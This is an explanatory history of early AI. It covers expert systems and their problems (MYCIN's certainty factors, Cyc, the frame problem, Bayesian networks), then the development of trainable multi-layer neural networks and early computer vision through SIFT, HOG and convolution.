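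MYCIN's developers had a further problem because they wanted to attach numbers to their rules. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reprints the team's emails from 1976, when Victor Yu was writing the meningitis rules and assigning certainty factors in steps of 0.05. Bill Clancey objected that no expert can weigh a fact without knowing what else is true of the patient. Jan Aikins doubted that a doctor in Boston could add a rule without damaging Yu's system, and suspected that East Coast specialists would reject Stanford's numbers anyway. If Aikins was right, the rules were much less independent than they looked.

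*Brittleness* is the tendency of a program to fail badly, and without warning, just outside the area its rules cover. In an example McCarthy gave in 1984, a user tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, and it recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would already have died from loss of fluid. McCarthy granted that any doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea, so a textbook could safely leave this out. The omission is dangerous in a program because the program can't fill the gap itself. MYCIN had no rule that a patient must stay alive for antibiotics to be of use, and no way to detect that the rule was missing.

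### Cyc

Douglas Lenat thought the cure for brittleness was to write down the common sense that specialists take for granted. In 1984 he started Cyc at MCC, a Texas research consortium of American companies. His staff entered everyday facts, for example that people are awake when they walk and that nobody can be in two places at once. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take at least 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. The staff were supposed to write entries by hand only until the program had enough knowledge to acquire the rest by reading.

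Cyc's facts did not fit together in one consistent list. For example, vampires do not exist, but Dracula is a vampire. Cyc therefore keeps statements in separate contexts, called *microtheories*, so that the first statement can be true in biology and the second in the novel. General-purpose logical inference over so many statements was also too slow, so Lenat's team wrote more than a thousand special-purpose reasoning modules, which meant people were writing much of the reasoning by hand as well as the knowledge.

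Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, went to see Cyc in 1994 with about a hundred questions of his own. When asked for a picture of someone relaxing, the system found a picture of three men in beachwear holding surfboards by connecting "relaxing" with the caption. But most of Pratt's questions were far too difficult for it.

Lenat moved the project to a company, Cycorp, in the mid-1990s and led it until his death in 2023. In a 2025 history of the project, Yuxi Liu estimated that it had grown to around 30 million statements and had taken about $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. Cycorp still sells Cyc as business software, with an emphasis on health care. Cyc is useful to some customers, but it never reached the point where it could learn by reading text instead of relying on people to type in knowledge. It is hard to say how close it came, because the company published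 few results on tests that outsiders could repeat.

### What an action leaves unchanged

Even someone with unlimited patience for writing down facts would face another obstacle, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. They were trying to prove in logic that one person could start a telephone conversation with another by looking up the number and dialling it. To complete the proof, they had to add a statement that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking something up in the telephone book.

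The *frame problem* is that a logical description of what an action changes does not imply that everything else stays the same. The obvious remedy is to add a statement, called a frame axiom, for each property that each action leaves unchanged. With 20 actions and 50 properties, this could take up to 1,000 statements, nearly all of them trivial. Every new action could require another 50.

McCarthy proposed replacing them with a general default that things change as little as the known facts allow. Researchers developed several logics that made this default precise. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, both at Yale, showed that it can give the wrong answer in a very small example, which became known as the *Yale shooting problem*.

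A man is alive, and a gun is unloaded. Somebody loads the gun, waits, and then shoots him. Loading makes the gun loaded, and shooting with a loaded gun kills the victim. Waiting has no stated effects. In the obvious version of events, two things change. The gun becomes loaded during the first action, and the man dies during the third.

But in another version, the gun mysteriously becomes unloaded while the person waits, so the shot does nothing and the man survives. Two things change here as well, since the gun becomes loaded and then unloaded. By the default's standard, neither version has an unnecessary change, because avoiding the death would require the gun to become unloaded, and keeping the gun loaded would result in the death. The man's death therefore did not follow from the logic, which had no way to express that a death with a cause is more believable than a gun unloading itself.

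Raymond Reiter of the University of Toronto published the standard solution in 1991, drawing on earlier work by several others. He wrote one axiom for each property, listing every way in which that property can become true or false. Ignoring the bullet that a shot uses up, the *successor-state axiom* for the gun is:

Loaded(do(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ [Loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ unload]

Here s is a situation and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in it. Under the axiom, the gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action was loading it, or it was already loaded and the action was not unloading it. Waiting is neither loading nor unloading, so a loaded gun is still loaded after a wait, and the version with the mysterious unloading contradicts the axiom. Under a similar axiom, the man is alive after an action if and only if he was alive before it and the action was not shooting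 him with a loaded gun, so he dies when the loaded gun is fired at him.

Fifty properties now need 50 axioms instead of up to 1,000 frame axioms, and each of the 50 mentions only the actions that affect its property. This depends on the author listing all of those actions. If a gun can also lose its ammunition when someone drops it, an axiom that omits dropping will give wrong answers. For domains that a person can describe completely, though, Reiter solved the problem McCarthy and Hayes had posed.

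Philosophers had meanwhile become interested in a broader problem. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a series of imaginary robots, the first of which happens to be called R1. It has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it, so it pulls out the wagon that carries the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its successor works out the consequences of each action beforehand, and the bomb goes off just after it has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot is designed to ignore irrelevant consequences, but the bomb goes off while it is listing them.

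Reiter's axioms don't help these robots, because somebody has to choose the properties and the relevant actions before the reasoning starts. Jerry Fodor argued that in ordinary thinking almost any belief can be relevant to any other, and that nobody had explained how people find the relevant ones without checking them all. Hubert Dreyfus had raised a related objection to symbolic AI. Hayes wrote that Fodor did not know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas. He was right about the name, since Fodor's question differs from the 1969 problem, but it is still a good question, and solving the narrower problem doesn't answer it.

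### From certainty factors to Bayesian networks

Logic deals with what is definitely true, whereas the experts behind MYCIN used words like "suggests". Certainty factors were a practical way to handle this uncertainty, but they failed as a theory.

One reason is that the formula X + Y(1 − X) treats every rule as independent evidence. Ten rules worth 0.2 each combine to give 0.89, even if they all reflect the same underlying fact. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes a related fault in the original method, which totalled the evidence for and against separately and subtracted one total from the other. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring a hypothesis to 0.999, but a single contrary rule worth 0.8 then cut it to 0.199, just below the threshold under which MYCIN ignored it. The team changed the formula in about 1977, so that the same evidence gave about 0.99. The change was sensible,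 but still nobody could say exactly what the number meant.

MYCIN's treatment recommendations depended little on the exact values of its certainty factors. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper rounded the factors to ever coarser scales and reran the ten meningitis cases. Even when they allowed only the values 0, 0.5 and 1, the recommended treatment changed in just three cases, although the list of suspected organisms changed in nine. Treatment changed less often because chains of reasoning were short and a single drug often covers many organisms. MYCIN's good results are therefore weak evidence for certainty factors. The MYCIN team accepted that the method might do badly where a program had to name the single best diagnosis.

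Treating rules as independent pieces of knowledge had a deeper fault. Suppose a burglar alarm is ringing. Under one rule, the alarm is evidence of a burglary, and under another, an earthquake is evidence that the alarm will ring. News of an earthquake then strengthens belief in the alarm, which strengthens belief in a burglary. The news should instead weaken belief in a burglary, because the earthquake explains the ringing.

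Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, developed *Bayesian networks* in the 1980s and set them out in a book in 1988. Each variable is a point in a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, and has a table of probabilities for each combination of its direct causes. In the alarm example, arrows run from burglary and earthquake to alarm. Imagine an unlucky house with a burglary on 1 per cent of nights and, independently, an earthquake on 2 per cent. The table for the alarm might be:

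| Burglary | Earthquake | Chance that the alarm rings |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 95% |
| yes | no | 90% |
| no | yes | 30% |
| no | no | 0.1% |

In 100,000 nights, 20 have both a burglary and an earthquake, and the alarm rings on 19 of them. It also rings on 882 nights with only a burglary, 594 with only an earthquake and about 97 with neither. Of these 1,592 nights with an alarm, 901 have a burglary, so the alarm raises the probability of a burglary from 1 per cent to 57 per cent. If the radio then reports an earthquake, only the 613 nights with both an alarm and an earthquake are still possible. Of those, 19 have a burglary, so the probability drops to 3 per cent. Nobody has to write a rule for this drop, because it follows from the table and the laws of probability.

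MYCIN's designers considered ordinary probability but decided against it. A full probability table for 40 yes-or-no variables needs about a trillion numbers, which no expert could supply. In a Bayesian network, a missing arrow means that one variable does not directly depend on another. If no variable has more than three direct causes, 40 variables need at most 320 numbers, and researchers can estimate these from records when available.

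The combinatorial explosion did not go away entirely. In 1990 Cooper, who had helped test MYCIN's certainty factors, proved that calculating exact probabilities in a Bayesian network is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on every network. In practice, many useful networks have few enough connections for exact methods to work, and approximations are often good enough for the rest.

### The market collapses

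None of this arrived in time for the companies selling expert systems. In 1987 Time reported that IBM had 50 systems in use and expected the number to double each year, while Du Pont had 200 and expected 2,000 by 1990. Suppliers had prepared for a boom. Some sold workstations designed for Lisp, the usual AI programming language, and others sold "shells", expert systems without the rules, which customers were to write themselves.

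*Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now* (1990), an issue of a trade newsletter from Cutter Information Corp., reports that several suppliers went out of business in 1987 and 1988, and that the Lisp companies realised very few customers wanted their tools. Buyers preferred software that ran on the computers they already had. Sales of mainframe tools roughly doubled in 1989, to about $22 million, and the newsletter listed several hundred substantial systems in use and several thousand small ones. It included a warning that no single figure was likely to be right, and its publisher had a reason to be optimistic because the newsletter was for managers of expert systems. Still, it is fairly clear that customers kept using expert systems after the suppliers collapsed.

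Many customers soon stopped using their expert systems. In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) notes that the market was predicted to reach $4 billion but reached only about a tenth of that. He traced systems from a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications and found that most had fallen into disuse by 1992, while about a third were thriving. He blamed management more than technical failure, because developers left, users never accepted the system, or the company's priorities changed. But losing developers is also a technical problem when a program needs constant attention from the few people who understand it, so the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck continued after a system went into service.

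Researchers solved the formal frame problem more clearly than any other obstacle of this period. Pearl's networks also solved the problem of combining uncertain evidence consistently, but they only partly solved the problem of how much calculation this took. Nobody found a way to write down common sense fast enough. Researchers eventually bypassed that obstacle by training language models on text that people had already written for other purposes, which also reduced brittleness. Lenat was wrong to assume that a program would need a vast stock of hand-written common sense before it could learn much from reading.

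## Training networks of more than one layer, 1957 to 2015

A program that learns from examples does not need anyone to write its knowledge down. But for almost thirty years, researchers could reliably train only one layer of weights in a neural network, and a network with one trainable layer cannot learn some very simple things.

### The perceptron's learning rule

Frank Rosenblatt began work on the perceptron at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in 1957. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the first machine, the Mark I. Its "retina" of 400 light sensors fed 512 association units, which in turn fed eight output units. Each association unit received signals from at most 40 sensors. The wiring from the sensors was fixed, so only the weights leading to the output units could change.

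The machine learned by adjusting an output unit's weights and threshold only when the unit gave a wrong answer. If the unit gave 0 instead of 1, the machine added each input to the corresponding weight and lowered the threshold by 1. If the unit gave 1 instead of 0, the machine subtracted each input from the corresponding weight and raised the threshold by 1.

The *perceptron convergence theorem* guarantees that if some setting of the weights classifies every example correctly, this rule will find one after a finite number of corrections. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar give Albert Novikoff's 1962 proof, which treats the weights as an arrow that starts with length zero. Let R be the length of the longest input and γ (gamma) the margin by which a correct setting separates the two classes. Each correction moves the arrow at least γ further in the direction of that correct setting, so T corrections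 move it at least Tγ. Because corrections happen only when the current weights are wrong, the arrow's total length after T corrections is at most R√T. An arrow cannot reach further in one direction than its total length, so Tγ ≤ R√T, which gives T ≤ (R/γ)².

For the function "or", which is 1 when at least one of two inputs is 1, this means at most 27 corrections. The guarantee applies only if a correct setting exists.

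### Why one unit cannot compute exclusive-or

*Exclusive-or* is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose a single unit could compute it with weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold θ (theta), giving 1 whenever its total is above θ. The weights would have to satisfy four conditions:

| Inputs | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
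| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. The first condition means θ is not negative, so 2θ is at least θ. Therefore w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. However it is trained, a single unit can get at most three of the four cases right.

A network can compute exclusive-or with one extra unit, called a *hidden unit*, between the inputs and the output. Each input has a weight of 1 to the output unit, whose threshold is 0.5. The hidden unit turns on only when both inputs are 1, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. With one active input, the output's total is 1, so it gives 1. With two, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it gives 0. Researchers knew this by 1961, when a review by J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to explain the limits of a single layer. Hawkins added that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate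 layers.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT wanted to know which patterns a perceptron could recognise if each association unit was connected to only part of the picture. They classified patterns by *order*, the smallest number of points from which each unit must be able to take input. Convexity (having no dents or holes) has an order of only three, because each unit can check two points and the point midway between them. The shape is not convex if any unit finds a white point between two black ones.

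*Parity*, whether the number of black points is odd, is the opposite extreme. With two points it is the same as exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one unit is connected to every point on the retina. Shuffling the points does not change parity, so if any perceptron computes it, averaging that perceptron's weights over all possible shuffles gives another that works. The averaged perceptron's total depends only on the number of black points, n. If no unit is connected to more than K points, this total is a polynomial in n of degree at most K. As n rises from 0 to the size of the retina, the answer switches between "even" and "odd" at every step, so the polynomial must cross the threshold that many times. A polynomial of degree K can cross it at most K times, so K must be at least the number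 of points on the retina. On the Mark I's retina, a unit would need 400 connections instead of 40.

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) showed that a perceptron whose units each see only part of a picture cannot always tell whether a figure is all in one piece. They considered a figure in two pieces, with two ends so far apart that no unit could see both. Changing either end alone joins the pieces, but changing both leaves the figure in two pieces. For the perceptron to be correct, each change alone must raise its total above the threshold. Since no unit can see both ends, making both changes raises the total by the sum of the two increases, and the perceptron wrongly reports a connected figure. This is the exclusive-or problem on the scale of a whole picture. An ordinary program can tell whether a figure is connected by tracing its edges while keeping track of just two positions.

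They also criticised how people used the convergence theorem. A machine that tries every possible setting of its weights will also eventually find a correct one, so the theorem is of little use without an estimate of the time required. For some patterns, that time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the retina.

Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people are also bad at these tasks. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. His reply is a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of human vision, but a weak defence of it as a general-purpose learning machine.

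Minsky and Papert had much less to say about networks with several layers. In the 1967 paper, they showed that two layers can compute parity easily. The first hidden unit turns on if there is at least one black point, the second if there are at least two, and so on. The output adds the first, subtracts the second, adds the third and keeps alternating, which gives 1 for an odd number of points and 0 for an even one. They conjectured that two layers would need an impractically large number of units to compute connectedness, but admitted they did not understand such machines very well. In the book, they gave only an "intuitive judgement" that extending the perceptron to many layers would be "sterile", and invited others to confirm or reject it.

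### Did the book end network research?

Olazaran, who in 1989 interviewed many of the people involved, found that two of the three main American groups had left neural network research by about 1966, before *Perceptrons* was published in 1969. The usual account nevertheless blames the book for the field's decline. The Open University, for example, notes that it often gets the credit for ending the perceptron's generous funding.

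Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had an excellent rule for training one layer and wanted one for two. Widrow recalled that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", and they switched to adaptive antennas, where the one-layer rule worked very well. The group at SRI, which included Nilsson and Hart, also failed to train a second layer, and turned to symbolic AI and robots when its money ran out. Rosenblatt continued until his death in 1971. The Office of Naval Research was probably his only sponsor, and one of its officials told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had been unable to attract larger sums well before Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* appeared.

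These dates show that the book came too late to cause the initial decline. Minsky and Papert may still have contributed to it, because Minsky had been publishing criticism of perceptrons since 1961 and most of the book's arguments were familiar by the middle of the decade. Minsky himself told an interviewer in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons until "our book put a stop to those". In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert admitted to "some hostility" behind the work, but complained that AI researchers had misread a study of one kind of network as a proof that all networks were bad.

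Olazaran later attributed this misreading to the rise of symbolic AI, which had institutions and money behind it and gained legitimacy from having no rival. His account convincingly explains how theorems about one layer came to count against networks with many, but it is less convincing about why people left, since Widrow and the SRI group both pointed to the same technical obstacle. The book probably did more to keep newcomers out in the 1970s than to drive anyone away in the 1960s.

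### Backpropagation

The training examples do not indicate whether a hidden unit should have been on or off. *Backpropagation* determines this by calculating each unit's effect on the error.

It needs units that respond smoothly. A small change to a weight usually has no effect on a unit that jumps from 0 to 1, so it gives no clue about which direction is better. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams therefore used the *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve:

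s(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here z is the unit's total minus its threshold. The output is close to 0 when z is very negative, 0.5 when z is zero, and close to 1 when z is large. The slope of the curve is output × (1 − output), so it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 when z is zero and almost zero at both ends.

This example uses the exclusive-or network described above, but with sigmoid units and different starting weights. Each input connects to both the hidden unit and the output unit with a weight of 1. The hidden unit has a threshold of 2 and connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. The output unit has a threshold of 1. Both inputs are 1, so the output should be 0.

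The network first calculates its answer. For the hidden unit, z = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so its output h is 0.5. For the output unit, z = 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, so its output o is also 0.5.

The error is E = ½(t − o)², where t is the correct answer. By the chain rule of calculus, the effect of a weight on the error is the product of the effects along the path between them. The calculation starts at the output and gives each unit an error signal, δ (delta), which shows how strongly and in which direction its total should change:

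δ for the output unit = (t − o) × o(1 − o) = −0.5 × 0.25 = −0.125

δ for the hidden unit = −0.125 × (−2) × h(1 − h) = 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625

The second line multiplies the output unit's signal by the weight connecting the two units and by the slope of the hidden unit. The result is positive, so the hidden unit should be more active. Because its weight is negative, more activity would lower the output, which was too high.

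Each weight then changes by the δ of the unit it leads to, times the signal it carries, times a chosen step size, here 1. Each unit's threshold changes by −δ.

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Each input to output | 1 | 0.875 |
| Hidden unit to output | −2 | −2.0625 |
| Each input to hidden unit | 1 | 1.0625 |
| Output threshold | 1 | 1.125 |
| Hidden threshold | 2 | 1.9375 |

With the new values, the output for the same inputs falls from 0.50 to about 0.38. Training repeats this many times for all four combinations of inputs. Papert described an experiment in which a small network needed 2,232 presentations to learn exclusive-or, and wondered whether to be more impressed that it learned at all or that it learned so slowly.

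In a network with more layers, the same step passes the error signals back from each layer to the one before. One backward pass finds the right direction to change every weight and takes about as much computation as calculating the output. Testing the weights one at a time would require a separate run for each, which is impractical for a network with a million weights.

### Who discovered it

Several people found backpropagation independently. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the general procedure in a 1970 master's thesis on how rounding errors accumulate in a long calculation. The mathematics is the same, although the thesis was not about neural networks.

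Paul Werbos developed the method at Harvard in the early 1970s with networks in mind. According to Olazaran, the thesis committee did not consider this enough for a doctorate, so Werbos applied the method to a statistical model of nationalism. The 1974 thesis mentioned networks only in passing. Werbos had also shown the idea to Minsky, who remembered it when Olazaran asked about the period but still thought it was "not a good discovery", because it learned slowly and could get stuck at a setting that no small change improves.

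David Parker in the United States and Yann LeCun in France described similar methods in 1985. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published theirs in 1986, and Rumelhart told Olazaran that they had not heard of Werbos until afterwards. Their main contribution was to show in experiments that hidden units could learn useful features of the data that nobody had specified. These results persuaded other researchers to try the method.

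### A proof that training is hard

In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest of MIT proved that training is computationally hard even for a network of three threshold units, two hidden and one output. They showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights let the network classify every example in a given set correctly, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

As Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar point out, this is a worst-case result, and the examples people collect in practice are not chosen to be as hard as possible. The satisfiability problem is also NP-complete, but solvers handle huge industrial cases of it. The theorem is also about finding a perfect answer with a network of fixed size. Someone training a network to read handwriting can accept a few errors and add units until training becomes easier.

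The extra units seem to matter a great deal. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained large image-recognition networks on images with random labels, so there was no pattern to discover. Ordinary training still fitted the labels almost perfectly. Blum and Rivest's proof still stands, but researchers can usually avoid the difficulty it describes by using a much larger network than necessary.

### Signals that fade

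Adding layers made networks much harder to train. Sepp Hochreiter identified the reason in his German-language diploma thesis in Munich in 1991, and Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi analysed it further in 1994.

In the worked example, the error signal was multiplied by a weight and by a slope on its way back to the hidden unit. The slope was 0.25, the largest a sigmoid can have. If the weights are about 1, the signal shrinks to a quarter of its size or less at every layer. After ten layers, at most 0.25¹⁰ of it remains, or about one millionth. The last layers learn while the first ones hardly change, so the later layers receive features that are still nearly random. Researchers call this the *vanishing gradient problem* because the gradient (the set of slopes that guides training) almost disappears.

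Larger weights do not reliably solve the problem. A weight of 8 with a slope of 0.25 doubles the signal at each layer, so after ten layers it is about a thousand times too large. Large weights also tend to push the units' outputs towards 0 or 1, where the slope is tiny.

The problem is worst in *recurrent networks*, which read a sequence one step at a time and feed their state back in at each step. Training one on a sequence of 100 steps is like training a network of 100 layers. Bengio and colleagues proved that if such a network stores information in a way that resists small disturbances, the error signal for steps far back in the sequence must fade. In their experiments, networks that had to remember one fact from the start of a sequence failed more often as the sequences got longer.

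### Memory cells and pretraining

Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a solution for recurrent networks in 1997, called *long short-term memory* (LSTM). Its central part is a cell that carries a number from one step to the next by addition:

new content = old content + input gate × new information

A cell carries its old content forward with a weight of exactly 1 and no sigmoid, so an error signal can travel back through it without shrinking. The input gate, a unit with an output between 0 and 1, learns when to let new information in. A second gate controls when the content affects the rest of the network. A cell can therefore hold a fact through many irrelevant inputs before the network uses it, and the networks in the 1997 paper learned to bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps.

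In 2000, Felix Gers and colleagues added a *forget gate*, which multiplies the old content by a number between 0 and 1 so that the network can clear it. If the gate stays at 0.99, about 37 per cent of the signal survives 100 steps. LSTM became the standard network for speech and text, and remained so until attention replaced it in the late 2010s.

Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published the first widely noticed remedy for ordinary layered networks in 2006. They trained one layer at a time, without labels, so no error signal had to cross more than one layer. The first layer learned to represent images well enough to reconstruct them from its own output. They then fixed its weights, used its output as the data for the second layer, and repeated the process for later layers. Finally, they adjusted the whole network together, starting from weights that already captured something about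 the images. The error rate on a standard test of handwritten digits was 1.25 per cent, compared with about 1.5 per cent for similar networks trained by backpropagation alone.

The improvement was modest, but it convinced many researchers that deep networks were worth another try. Four years later Dan Cireşan and colleagues, working with Schmidhuber, reduced the error on the same test to 0.35 per cent using plain backpropagation. Their network had five hidden layers, and they trained it on a graphics processor with slightly distorted copies of the digits. Vanishing gradients had evidently only slowed the training of networks this deep, and enough computation and data could make up for that.

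### Better starting weights and simpler units

In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Bengio examined how signals change as they pass through an untrained deep network. When each unit adds up 1,000 inputs multiplied by small random weights, the typical size of the total depends on the spread of the weights. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the variance of the signal (its average squared size) falls to a tenth at each layer, and to a ten-billionth after ten layers. With a standard deviation of about 0.032, which is one divided by the square root of 1,000, the variance stays the same.

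The error signals going backwards need the same treatment, but their size depends on the number of units each layer feeds instead of the number it receives from. Glorot and Bengio compromised by setting the variance of the starting weights to 2 divided by the sum of the two numbers. On a test with pictures of simple shapes, changing only the random starting weights in this way lowered the error of a network with five hidden layers from about 27 per cent to 16 per cent.

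The sigmoid was also a poor choice. A *rectified unit* outputs its total if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is 1 whenever it is active, so ten active units in a row multiply the error signal by 1 instead of a millionth. Vinod Nair and Hinton showed in 2010 that such units worked well. The next year, Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio found that deep networks of rectified units reached their best results without pretraining when they had plenty of labelled data. "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", the 2012 paper on the image classifier AlexNet, reported that a small test network learned six times faster with rectified units than with an S-shaped function.

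A rectified unit stops learning for good if its total is negative for every example, because its slope is then always 0. Rectified units also set roughly half of their signals to 0, so they need starting weights with twice the variance given by Glorot and Bengio's formula. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft showed that a 30-layer network learned with this correction but made no progress without it.

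### Keeping signals in range during training

Training changes a network's weights, so even well-chosen starting weights do not stay good. *Batch normalisation*, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced in 2015, corrects the scale of each unit's totals throughout training. Networks usually learn from small batches of examples. For each unit, the method subtracts the batch's average from each total and divides by the batch's standard deviation. Totals of 4, 6, 8 and 10 become roughly −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. The network then multiplies each result by one learned number and adds another, which allows a different scale if that works better.

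With batch normalisation and a few changes it made possible, such as larger weight updates, an image classifier reached its previous accuracy in one-fourteenth as many training steps. Ioffe and Szegedy thought the method worked because each layer no longer had to keep adapting to shifts in the output of the layer below. In 2018, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT tested this explanation by adding random shifts after the normalisation, and the network still trained about as well as before. They argued that normalisation instead makes the error change more smoothly as the weights change, so larger updates are safe. The method's practical benefit was never in doubt, but the explanation researchers had relied on when they adopted it was probably wrong.

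### The 56-layer network

By 2015 researchers could train networks with dozens of layers, but Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun found that adding layers could make a network worse. On a standard set of small photographs, a plain network with 56 layers made more errors than one with 20.

The 56-layer network did worse than the 20-layer one even on the training examples, so the cause was not overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Vanishing gradients were also an unlikely cause, since the networks used batch normalisation and the team found that the error signals were of a healthy size. The result is strange because the deeper network could match the smaller one by copying its 20 layers and using the other 36 to pass the signal on unchanged. Training failed to find this solution or anything as good.

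He and colleagues made that solution easy to find. In a *residual network*, each block of layers calculates a correction, F(x), and adds it to its input, x:

output = x + F(x)

The block can pass the signal on unchanged by shrinking its weights until its correction is zero, whereas an ordinary block would have to learn weights that reproduce its input exactly. Adding x also helps the error signal. The slope of the output with respect to x is 1 plus the slope of F, so the signal gets through even if the slope of F is tiny. The memory cell in LSTM works the same way, but across time steps instead of layers. Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Schmidhuber had made this link explicit a few months earlier with *highway networks*, which used learned gates to control how much of the input to pass on.

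With residual connections, extra depth helped again. The error on new photographs was 8.75 per cent with 20 layers, 6.97 per cent with 56 and 6.43 per cent with 110. A network with 1,202 layers classified its 50,000 training photographs almost perfectly, but its error on new ones rose to 7.93 per cent. This time the likely cause was overfitting, because the network was far too large for so few photographs.

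## Teaching machines to recognise what they see, 1966 to 2012

Researchers tested these deep networks mainly on photographs. People name the objects in a photograph without effort, and AI researchers had been trying to automate the skill since the 1960s.

### MIT's summer project

In *The Summer Vision Project*, Papert (1966) set out a plan for MIT's summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system". He divided the work among eleven people. Some programs would measure colour and texture and join similar points into regions. Others would trace the outline of each region and describe its shape, and the last would name the object by comparing the description with a list. In July the scenes would contain only balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, in front of a plain background. In August the workers would add cigarette packets with writing on them, then tools and cups.

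According to Nilsson (2010), the job was much harder than Papert expected, but it started MIT's long-running research on vision. People often tell the story as a joke about researchers who thought a student could solve vision in one summer. Turk (2016), in *50 years of computer vision*, reports Minsky's reply that the group was not so naive and had one specific early system in mind. The memo supports Minsky about the scope, but it allowed two months to get from plain bricks to cups, which was very optimistic.

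### Why rules for blocks failed on photographs

Lawrence Roberts, another MIT student, had written a program in 1963 that recognised simple solid objects in photographs. It detected abrupt changes in brightness, joined them into lines and matched the resulting drawing to stored shapes. Adolfo Guzman then wrote SEE, which sorted the surfaces in a line drawing into separate blocks. Guzman painted wooden blocks black and their edges white to get clean enough drawings from photographs.

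Ordinary blocks were much harder. *1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) describes a scene of three dull white cubes against a dark background. The brightness changed at the edges of the cubes, but also at two shadow boundaries, a reflection of one cube in another and a spot of dirt. No fixed threshold for the change in brightness can separate the edges from the rest. If one face has a brightness of 200 and the next has 100, a program that looks for differences above 60 will find the edge. In half the light, the values are 100 and 50, and the program misses it. A lower threshold would find the edge again, along with more of the shadows and dirt.

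Minsky and Papert called most earlier attempts "rather fruitless" and blamed their design. The programs removed noise, sharpened the picture, found edges, grouped them into objects and then identified the objects, and mistakes at each stage carried over to the next. If each of the five stages were right 80 per cent of the time, and the mistakes were independent, the whole sequence would be right only 33 per cent of the time.

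Researchers used knowledge of objects to guide the search for missing edges. A program that had found most of a block could work out where a missing edge should be and look there. This helped with blocks, but someone had to supply the knowledge. David Waltz catalogued thousands of ways for lines to meet so that a program could cope with shadows and cracks, but his catalogue covered only objects with flat faces.

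### Features designed by hand

By about 2000, many researchers had stopped trying to recover whole outlines and were describing small patches of the image instead. The most successful method was SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), which *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (Lowe, 2004) explains in full.

SIFT blurs the image by different amounts and picks out spots that differ from their surroundings at some level of blur. A typical image of 500 by 500 pixels has about 2,000 of them. Around each spot, the program measures how steeply and in which direction the brightness changes at 16 × 16 points. It divides these points into 16 squares and adds up the changes in each of eight directions for each square, which gives 128 numbers.

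These numbers change little when the lighting does. Making every pixel brighter by the same amount doesn't change the differences between pixels. Doubling the contrast doubles all 128 numbers, but the program then scales them to a standard length, which cancels the doubling. The program also measures directions relative to the main direction of the patch, so turning the picture has little effect.

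To recognise an object, Lowe's program looked for similar patches in a database. It accepted a match only if the best candidate was clearly closer than the second best, which removed 90 per cent of the false matches and fewer than 5 per cent of the correct ones. Three matches that agreed on an object's position, size and angle could be enough to identify it. The program found a toy train and a toy frog, both partly hidden in clutter, in less than 0.3 seconds. However, it was reliable only if a solid object had turned by no more than about 30 degrees from its position in the stored picture, and it could recognise that particular toy frog but not frogs in general.

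Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs used similar measurements to find a whole category, people, in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005). Their method, HOG, described a window of 64 by 128 pixels with 3,780 numbers, and a program learned from examples which of them indicated a person. It separated people from backgrounds almost perfectly on an older test, so Dalal and Triggs created a harder one with more than 1,800 people. HOG missed about 10 per cent of these people when set to allow one false alarm in 10,000 windows. That rate still means nearly one false alarm per photograph, because a program has to check thousands of windows in each.

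SIFT and HOG both used features that people had designed. Lowe expected future systems to learn some of their features, particularly for recognising general categories of objects.

### Convolution

*Convolution* means sliding a small grid of numbers, called a filter, across an image. At each position, the program multiplies each number in the filter by the pixel beneath it and adds up the results. This filter, which Irwin Sobel devised at Stanford in 1968, detects vertical edges:

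| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −2 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 |

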